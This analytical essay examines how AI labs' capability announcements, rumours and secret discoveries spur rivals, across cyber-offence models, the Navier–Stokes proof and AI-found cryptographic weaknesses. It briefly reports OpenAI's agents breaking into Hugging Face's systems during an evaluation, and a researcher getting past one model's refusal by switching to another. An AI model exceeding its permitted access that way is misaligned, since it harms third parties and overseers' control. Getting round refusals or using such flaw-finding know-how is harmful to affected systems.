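AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the security tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could no longer measure its ability. The two companies achieved these results within weeks of each other, too close together for one to have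 copied the other.

Not every large developer had made the same advance. On a test in which models must carry out complete attacks, Epoch AI lists Mythos at 29.2 per cent, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero. The comparison is a little unfair to Google because Gemini 3 Pro was an older model. Still, if a common cause was behind the advance but had taken full effect at only two companies by April, other developers would have something to learn from the news.

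### What the announcement could have changed

Anthropic's example may have affected how OpenAI released its models. OpenAI already had an access programme, but over the following months it repeatedly released a general version of a model with strong safeguards and a less restricted one for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced security work in testing, compared with 1.5 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol.

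Governments probably had more influence on release decisions than Anthropic did directly. American officials urged banks to test Mythos, and British financial regulators hurried to assess its risks. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the launch of GPT-5.6 in June while US officials reviewed its potential for misuse. Mythos plausibly made officials more demanding, and if so, its announcement slowed a rival's release by several weeks. But officials had already questioned company leaders about the security of their models before Mythos was announced.

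Within about a week of the announcement, investors were offering to back Anthropic at a valuation of $800 billion, according to Semafor. That was more than double its valuation two months earlier. OpenAI wrote to some of its investors that its larger supply of computing power gave it an advantage over Anthropic (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast, so we can't credit Mythos with the whole rise in its valuation. But a rival that already believed a hacking model was feasible could learn from the investors' offers that such a model was worth more than expected.

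These pressures had months to affect later training, and the obvious place to look is Astra. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for this unreleased model. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
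- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at this level. In tests led by human experts, Astra had broken through the defences of a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks from known flaws and on which Mythos had stood out. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra did far better on the new version than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating much less text.

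Astra's abilities sound much like those Anthropic claimed for Mythos in April, though nobody has published an assessment of Mythos against OpenAI's definition. The 147-day interval was long enough for OpenAI to change Astra's training in response to Mythos, particularly the later stages. OpenAI has not said when that training began or whether it gave hacking more weight after April. It described the August results as advances in both coding and security, as we would expect if the ability came from general improvement. OpenAI also had its own proof from GPT-5.5 that the approach worked.

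OpenAI's caution over Astra also had a separate cause. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an earlier evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards, including part of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted one of these on 28 August. When it released Astra, it planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. It was also warning the public about the model, although its leaders had complained about fear and restriction in April.

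OpenAI's declaration that Astra was Critical could hardly have changed what Anthropic believed was feasible, because Anthropic had announced a similar ability five months before and had since released the somewhat stronger Mythos 5. The same day, Anthropic released updated models that interrupted legitimate work less often, and some users had about 60 per cent fewer security-related interventions per session. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* attributes the change to customers' complaints about refusals. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave each a reason to reassure customers and governments whatever the other did.

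The speed of OpenAI's progress mattered more than its cause to the defenders Anthropic wanted to help. By early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that their promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies were further behind. In July 2026 AISI found that two of their open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap for open-weight models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Also in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, judged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models.

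If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would reach Mythos's level between early August and early November 2026, or later, since Mythos was so far ahead of most models of its time. Distillation from Mythos probably did not narrow the gap much in the first months, because only selected organisations could use the model. Chinese developers could still copy general coding skill from other American models sold to the public, and some hacking ability would come with it.

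Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot limit the model to vetted users or reliably keep filters in place. If AISI is right that hacking ability comes with general improvement in coding and reasoning, Chinese developers that publish their weights will release that ability too, whether or not the news about Mythos persuaded them to aim for it.

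## The rumour that preceded OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in finite time.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Six were still open on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI heard a rumour that two of them had been solved. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI then set a new internal model to work on all the open problems. About 88 hours after the first AI agents started, a group of some 10,000 agents had proved that a fluid's speed can grow without limit, which mathematicians call a blow-up.

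With Claude Mythos Preview, we could only infer from dates whether Anthropic's news had affected OpenAI. This time OpenAI acknowledged the influence, writing that it was "inspired by these rumors" as well as by the new model's results. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) quotes Sam Altman on the reports about Anthropic's models: "We were curious if ours could do it too".

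Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, whose work led to the rumour, disputes much of OpenAI's account but not the order of events. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt after information about his work had reached the company.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge make their breakthrough on related equations |
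| 28 August | OpenAI begins training the new model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumour and starts its effort |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof by computer and talks to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

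### What OpenAI could learn from the rumour

The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in his spare time, had found blow-ups in three simpler models of fluids, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, according to Understanding AI. They also believed they had a proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes but had not verified it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

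By the time the rumour reached OpenAI, it had grown to include two Millennium problems. It still had the effect of an existence proof, because OpenAI did not need to be sure it was true before spending a few days on a test. In the earlier example of two labs, the sceptical lab likewise resumed work after an announcement it still mostly doubted.

Many people also credited the supposed solutions to Anthropic, although the company had no official part in the project. OpenAI might have been more eager to spend millions of dollars to match its main competitor than to match a professor and a collaborator. Altman's remark is compatible with OpenAI having acted because it learned that AI could solve such problems, because it did not want Anthropic to be the only company whose AI could, or both.

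According to OpenAI, the rumour contained no method. The Clay Institute's description offers four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Versions A and B require a proof that the flow stays smooth, while C and D require a proof that it can blow up, possibly under a smooth outside force. OpenAI gave the two kinds to separate groups of agents.

OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found that they can, even without an outside force. This surprised OpenAI's researchers, who had presumably not been confident the model could do it. They decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution to build on. The winning group proved versions C and D.

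By OpenAI's own account, the rumour prompted it to try the whole list, but it decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of the Euler result. The concentrated effort lasted at most about 38 of the 88 hours.

However, the rumour seems to have become more specific while the agents were working. When OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge on 6 September, the rumour had led it to believe that they had solved Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Terence Tao had already posted on 3 September about what it would mean for AI to solve that problem. Buckmaster, who works on fluid equations, wrote to OpenAI the same day. The Euler result took about 50 hours, so it cannot have arrived before 3 September either.

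OpenAI may therefore have had two reasons to focus on Navier–Stokes when it did, although it gives only one. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, points out that OpenAI did not say where the rumour came from.

### Buckmaster's questions about the method

Both teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. The mathematicians' technique builds a blow-up by adding together an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow driven by a smooth force. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023 they had constructed a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI teams appear to have found ways to make the force smooth.

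Most mathematicians in the field were simulating a likely blow-up on a computer and then proving that the errors in the simulation could not change the outcome. Buckmaster wrote that almost nobody else was following the approach he and Alpöge had chosen, and he was suspicious when OpenAI got there with the same approach within days. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to outside forces only after learning of the pair's work.

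If that is true, OpenAI received information about the method as well as news of a success. With a hint to concentrate on versions C and D, it would have known which answer to look for and which part of the literature to read. That could have saved a lot of searching, even if no one shared any of the proof.

Buckmaster was also worried because he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked whether the new model had seen or trained on those sessions. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked again about training. In its public account, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its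 products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out.

Having access to the drafts during the search is different from having trained on them earlier. Notebookcheck reports that another mathematician, Thom, had already complained that an assurance from OpenAI about private chats covered only direct access. Users can switch off training on their conversations but cannot check what the setting does.

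Buckmaster's position hardened. In his first statement, quoted in CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, he said, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." Two weeks later he told NPR that he believed someone had tipped OpenAI off about the approach, or that its agents had found out, though he called the evidence circumstantial (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). OpenAI denied using the pair's prompts or proofs.

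The two sides also disagreed over credit. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's account of the mathematics. Two of the four official versions allow an outside force, so a team that tried every version would have tried these. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, where they could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. OpenAI's Euler result is also stronger than the pair's because it needs no outside force. A team copying their route would more naturally have reached the weaker result first. Altman said once OpenAI could compare the approaches, they appeared to differ.

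Both teams relied on the same published papers, which is enough to explain the resemblance and, I think, the likelier explanation. A tip about which papers mattered is still possible. OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence that could settle the question, including its prompts, logs and training data.

### What the new model could do without the rumour

The rumour cannot have prompted OpenAI to start training its new model, because training began four days before OpenAI heard the rumour. OpenAI described the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. During the 88 hours, OpenAI also replaced the agents' model with a version that had trained for longer.

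OpenAI was unlikely to leave such a model untested on famous problems for long. In May it had used AI to settle a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős, and on 6 October it released 706 mathematical results at once. Navier–Stokes was an obvious choice. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had agreed it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved, although he said this after it had been solved.

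I suspect that OpenAI would have tried Navier–Stokes by early October even without the rumour, and that the rumour brought its proof forward by a few weeks. The October release is imperfect evidence for this, because the September success may have encouraged OpenAI to attempt more problems. Still, even a few weeks could decide who came first. Buckmaster and Alpöge were close behind, and on 20 November, having had ten weeks to study OpenAI's proof, they announced a stronger result.

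The rumour concerned two Millennium problems, but it raised OpenAI's hopes for all six. The company tried them all and solved only Navier–Stokes. Higher hopes were not enough to make the other five solvable that week. Unlike them, Navier–Stokes had a recent line of published work that stopped one step short of the answer.

This comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI moved agents off the other problems after the Euler result, and a longer effort might have solved another of them. The agents produced roughly 300 billion tokens (units of text), about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. The remaining 170 billion covered the five other Millennium problems, the Euler problem and several more.

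### Whether it prompted the Riemann proof

On 20 November Alpöge published a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. It was the second Millennium problem solved with AI in under three months. Several facts suggest that OpenAI's success did not inspire the proof.

When Alpöge graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish television channel that solving the problem was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. By August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes news, Anthropic had also asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Anthropic reported that Claude had failed but had produced a new partial result.

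A later announcement by OpenAI is a better candidate. On 6 October it reported a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes as an important stepping stone. Alpöge's timeline of his proof begins the same day and ends 41 days later, on 16 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). OpenAI's news may have prompted him to start, or he may have been about to start anyway. The first entry already includes a technical idea, which suggests he had thought about the problem beforehand.

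Alpöge credits OpenAI with influencing his work on fluids. He wrote in the note announcing the Riemann proof that the company's earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall". If so, OpenAI's successes raised Alpöge's confidence, his progress with Buckmaster started a rumour, and the rumour prompted OpenAI to try the problem. The pair had been working for almost a year by September, so OpenAI's example may have helped sustain the project but not started it.

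People outside the companies did not conclude from Navier–Stokes that the Riemann hypothesis would soon follow. Professional-grade forecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In October Tao suggested that humans and AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Anthropic and OpenAI had less need to reason from someone else's success because they could test their own unreleased models.

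Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November. If the proof holds, it will be a simultaneous discovery of the kind Robert Merton collected, and OpenAI's September proof cannot explain it.

### When searching is cheap

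Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, had described something similar in computer security a few days before the Navier–Stokes rumour. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) reports that maintainers of an OCaml project had shared a fix for a security flaw so that others could discuss it. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving automated probes for such a flaw. The probes would normally have taken a few days to start, long enough for maintainers to prepare a release.

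Madhavapeddy then used his own AI agents to show that a slight hint could be enough to find a flaw. When one company's model refused the task, he switched to another's.

Willison connected the two cases, asking whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now lead people to spend millions of dollars to get there first. It might, because AI has lowered the cost of looking. As with the two labs, a search is worth trying when the chance of success is greater than the cost divided by the value of succeeding.

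OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science. Suppose, for illustration, that the prestige of solving a Millennium problem was worth $150 million to the company. A $15 million attempt would then be worthwhile if OpenAI thought the chance of success was above 10 per cent. If the same search cost $100 million, it would need to be 67 per cent confident. An attacker who can check a hint for $10 and hopes to gain $10,000 needs only a one-in-a-thousand chance. A vague or even false rumour can easily raise someone's confidence past one in a thousand or 10 per cent, but it will seldom raise it to 67 per cent.

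Speed matters as well as price. OpenAI's agents produced the proof in less than four days, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The company would have known within a week or so whether the rumour was worth pursuing, whereas a government that started a bomb programme in 1945 had to commit itself for years.

The security cases are weaker evidence for the effect of a bare rumour than they may appear. A public fix reveals which part of the code changed, as well as the existence of a flaw. PentesterLab (2026) puts the cost of trying to reconstruct a flaw from such a fix at almost zero, but that estimate assumes access to the fix, which a rumour does not provide. Madhavapeddy also saw only probes, which do not show that anyone broke in.

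People are searching for security flaws much more, even without a hint. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-transfer program rclone, received about 20 reports of security flaws through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters of the recent ones contained something that needed attention. Once searching takes little enough effort, somebody will check everything, and a rumour can only bring forward a discovery that was coming soon anyway.

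A hint should matter most when each search is cheap but there are too many places to look. If a thorough search of one program costs $1,000, searching 10,000 programs costs $10 million, and a hint that identifies the right one saves nearly all of it. Bostrom calls the danger of such a hint an attention hazard. Only six Millennium problems were open, and OpenAI could afford to try them all, so by OpenAI's account the rumour had more effect on when it searched than on which problems it tried.

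Searching with little effort also requires an easy way to recognise success. Lean can check a proof, and an attack on a test system either works or fails. It is much harder to tell whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the eight-week trial with 153 people left that uncertain. A developer that heard a rival had crossed a biology threshold could not respond with a four-day automated search for the same ability, because it would not know when the search had succeeded.

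A company cannot train a new frontier model in 88 hours, but it may already have one with an ability that nobody has tested, either because nobody thought to or because the test did not seem worth the computing bill. OpenAI was in roughly this position on 1 September. When a rival announces what its model can do, such a company only has to try its own model on the same task, so the follow time can shrink to a few days. The announcement helps most when the two companies' models are already close in ability. This differs from theoretical models of research races, in which a competitor close behind has little to learn.

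Understanding AI argues that if everyone behaved as OpenAI did, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was ready to publish, even though their field depends on openness. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's haste had forced him to publish papers he was not happy with. OpenAI says it never had the details of his work, so keeping them secret would not have protected him. When a company announces a discovery but withholds the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026, everyone with a strong model still learns that there is something to find.

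## Secret discoveries in cryptography, 1970 and 2026

In an older case from cryptography, people knew that something could be done before they knew how. Hardly anyone outside GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, heard about it for more than twenty years.

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, such as a list of numbers that controlled the scrambling. They needed a safe way to deliver it, often a courier, and cryptographers generally assumed this was unavoidable. James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, began to doubt it after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reports that an unknown researcher there had suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver knew what had been added and could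 subtract it, so the caller needed no secret.

The telephone scheme was impractical, but it showed Ellis that a message could be safe if the receiver took part in scrambling it. In an internal 1970 paper, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, he proved that the same was possible for written messages. The proof relied on imaginary tables far too large to build, so GCHQ could not use it. Ellis later called it an existence theorem.

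Ellis's colleagues looked for a practical method for more than three years and failed. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had specialised in number theory, joined the agency in September 1973. About six weeks later, according to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999), a colleague mentioned the idea to Cocks, who worked out a method in about half an hour.

### How public-key encryption works

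In public-key encryption, the receiver has two keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key can unscramble it. The system relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. As Hunt (2026) explains in *Quantum pioneers who perfected secrecy receive Turing Award*, multiplying two numbers is easy, but working out the original numbers from their product is hard.

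The best-known version is RSA, which takes its name from Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. It works like this with very small numbers:

1. The receiver chooses two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with a power, 3.
2. The sender wants to send the number 4. The sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 9.
3. The receiver raises 9 to a private power, 27, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

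The receiver calculated the private power, 27, from the two primes, 5 and 11. Subtracting 1 from each prime and multiplying the results gives 4 × 10 = 40, and 27 works because 3 × 27 = 81, which is one more than a multiple of 40. An eavesdropper who knows only 55 and the public power, 3, could do the same after factoring 55 into 5 and 11. Factoring 55 is easy, but the products in common use have more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor them.

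Cocks's method differed slightly from this because it used the published product itself as the power. The Aperiodical describes it as essentially the same as RSA, but devised four years earlier.

### The same discoveries outside GCHQ

GCHQ kept all this secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, along with a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. They did not know of the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, at MIT, read Diffie and Hellman's paper and devised RSA in 1977. The GCHQ dates in the table come from the internal reports listed in a textbook in O'Reilly's online library.

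| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A practical method using prime numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

Researchers outside GCHQ therefore reached every one of its main results within two to six years, without knowing that GCHQ had already done so. In 1974, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, also devised a way for strangers to agree on a key. The work inside and outside GCHQ likely had common causes. Computers were becoming cheap enough to use for arithmetic on enormous numbers, and as more organisations used computers, delivering secret keys to all of them was becoming a burden.

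GCHQ's mathematicians had better evidence than the MIT researchers that a method existed, because Ellis had given them a proof. Diffie and Hellman had only described what a public-key system would have to do and admitted that they could not supply one. Yet GCHQ took almost four years to get from the idea to a method, while MIT took about one. The most likely reason is that Diffie and Hellman published their paper, so anyone with the right background could read it. Only a few people were cleared to read Ellis's, and for three years none of them thought of prime numbers.

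Ellis's proof persuaded GCHQ to search for a working method, and Cocks might never have thought about the problem without it. But the search made little progress for years, until Cocks learned of the proof and found a method within an hour. If he had joined the agency in 1970, we might now cite this case as evidence that existence proofs lead to quick results.

GCHQ gained little from its head start. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that GCHQ hesitated to use the discovery because it was unsure whether the method was foolproof. GCHQ did not publish its claim until December 1997, and most of the evidence for the dates comes from GCHQ itself. The security researcher Ross Anderson questioned the claim at the time. The case may also be unrepresentative, since GCHQ could reveal this secret with little harm to itself once everyone else had found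 it.

### What Anthropic published in July 2026

Public-key methods such as RSA protect most internet traffic, but a large quantum computer could break them. NIST, the American standards agency, has therefore been selecting replacements, known as post-quantum standards. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in one candidate, the digital signature scheme HAWK.

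Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model found and confirmed the weakness in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the weakness reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so no real system was at risk.

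The second result concerned AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Anthropic's model made the best known attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster, although the attack remains far from practical. The work nearly ended early because the model kept concluding that it could not be done. Its first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind. A researcher then told it that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try, and it reorganised its search around new ideas. Later it proposed switching to another cipher, and the researcher refused. It came up with the central idea three days after a last message of encouragement.

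Low confidence had stopped the search here, much as it stops the sceptical lab in the simple model of research. The researcher had no proof that a better attack existed, but encouragement was enough to restart the search. The messages also told the AI model what kind of result to look for, so the case does not isolate the effect of belief. Still, a rival whose model stops searching for the same reason can now truthfully tell it that somebody has succeeded.

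On the day of Anthropic's announcement, *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reported that a separate team had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. The cryptographer Matthew Green suggested on the blog Cryptography Engineering that two teams might succeed at once because Anthropic's attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. He added that too few people had ever studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attacks remained.

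Anyone who read these reports in July could infer that searching for cryptographic weaknesses was worth trying and roughly what it would cost. Checking the results was harder. A program that recovers HAWK keys can be checked by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result. Anthropic ended its report by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with an immediate effect on real systems.

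### The announcements of November and December

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, they said researchers had made the discoveries separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

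The statement followed three weeks of private briefings, rumours and official warnings. Most of the dates below come from commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The first and third come from Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic shares a different set of results with outside cryptographers |
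| 25 November | The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that AI companies are almost certainly sitting on cryptographic "bombshells" |
| 26 November | *Nature* asks whether AI has cracked internet encryption |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the results it shared on 16 November |
| 2 December | The US government warns of AI discoveries that affect cryptography now in use |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they made such discoveries |

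The companies later said that the weaknesses they were withholding were unrelated to the papers of 30 November. Those papers concern the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Their main result is a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer and, at the key sizes used in practice, would be much slower than existing attacks.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government secrets as well as collecting foreign ones, urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agency as calling the new discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a second statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The two statements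 are compatible because adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year still matters for secrets that must be kept for a decade.

The NSA had also tried to restrain the research, though accounts differ on what it asked for. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend the work. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* summarises a Financial Times report that the NSA wanted only small, tightly defined teams to continue, in close coordination with the agency. The Turkish article *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi* cites Axios as reporting that Google had also been asked to pause temporarily, and that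 nobody outside knew which companies had complied. AFP took the joint statement as a sign that Anthropic and OpenAI were still running tests.

### What two separate discoveries suggest

If two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, a third with a similar model could probably do so as well. Suppose the third company had thought it equally likely that a serious search would succeed 60 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time. It would then put its own chance of success at 35 per cent. One success elsewhere should raise this to 53 per cent, and a second independent success only to 59 per cent. If the second company had acted on a tip about the first, its success would be weaker evidence and should raise the estimate by less than six points.

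There is a good case for a common cause. Both companies test their models' cryptographic ability before release, both had models that were improving quickly at mathematics, and their researchers could read the same papers. The two earlier attacks on the HAWK scheme, in July, also came from different models at about the same time.

The word "separately" rules out a joint project but not influence. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers at the two companies know one another. Three months earlier, OpenAI had attacked the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumour about an Anthropic mathematician's work. Anyone at one company who heard that the other had suddenly restricted access to its cryptography results would have learned that there was something to find.

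Public rumours are a less likely explanation. According to the Financial Times, the NSA made its request after a discovery and before the public rumours began, so at least one of the discoveries came before about 25 November. This does not rule out private rumours, and without the exact dates outsiders cannot tell whether the second discovery followed the first by a day or by three months.

The companies have also not said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, it was probably easy for the best models to find. If they found different ones, each discovery is less of a repetition of the other, but existing cryptography may contain more weaknesses than previously thought.

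The government could also have spread the news. If Google had found nothing when the NSA asked it to pause, Google would have learned from the request that the agency expected such a search to succeed, although it could hardly have acted on this openly while the agency was asking it to stop.

### Warning defenders without helping attackers

The case for announcing the weaknesses is that replacing cryptography takes years. Engineers have to find every system that relies on the old methods, and some hardware cannot be updated. American officials had been aiming for 2031, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own change up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Urging people to hurry without announcing the weaknesses would have been less persuasive, since governments had already been urging it for years because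 of quantum computers.

An attacker can learn from the same announcement that the search is worthwhile. The announcement also narrows the search a little, because it reveals that the weaknesses are mathematical, that they affect cryptographic methods now in use and not the post-quantum standards, and that AI models found them. In Bostrom's terms, the companies withheld the data hazard (the methods of attack) but could not warn anyone without releasing some of the idea hazard.

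Outside confirmation strengthens both effects. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on the discovery and that it was "a big deal". Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that it was new and valid. When a company publishes a conclusion but withholds the evidence, as Anthropic has also done with the speed of its own research, defenders may suspect exaggeration. Whitehouse's remark gave them a reason to act, and any foreign intelligence service that had doubted the companies a reason to start looking.

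How much this helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already believed. The July searches cost about $100,000 each. If a search of methods now in use cost a hundred times as much, or $10 million, and success were worth $1 billion to an intelligence service, the search would be worth trying at any chance of success above 1 per cent. A service with a strong enough model probably already put its chances above that in July. The December news would then have little effect on whether it searched, though it might make the service more willing to continue after months of failure. For a service without such a model, getting one is the bigger obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening their models' safeguards against this use, but that would not stop an attacker from using an open-weight model.

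The companies defended their continued research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The history of public-key encryption supports this, since GCHQ's silence did not stop researchers at Stanford and MIT from making the same discoveries. The US government seems to expect the same. In a joint statement on 2 December, its agencies anticipated that such abilities would reach cybercriminals and hostile states (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026).

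But a pause could still delay adversaries. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to protect their own systems, and most organisations will surely need longer, so a delay of even six months would be useful. Research at the companies could also help adversaries get there sooner, because they could steal a finished attack. CBS News reports concern about this. Goldwasser's argument is therefore a better reason to expect the weaknesses to come out than to refuse a short pause. The companies also argue that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. Pausing would lose some of that time if an adversary was already close.

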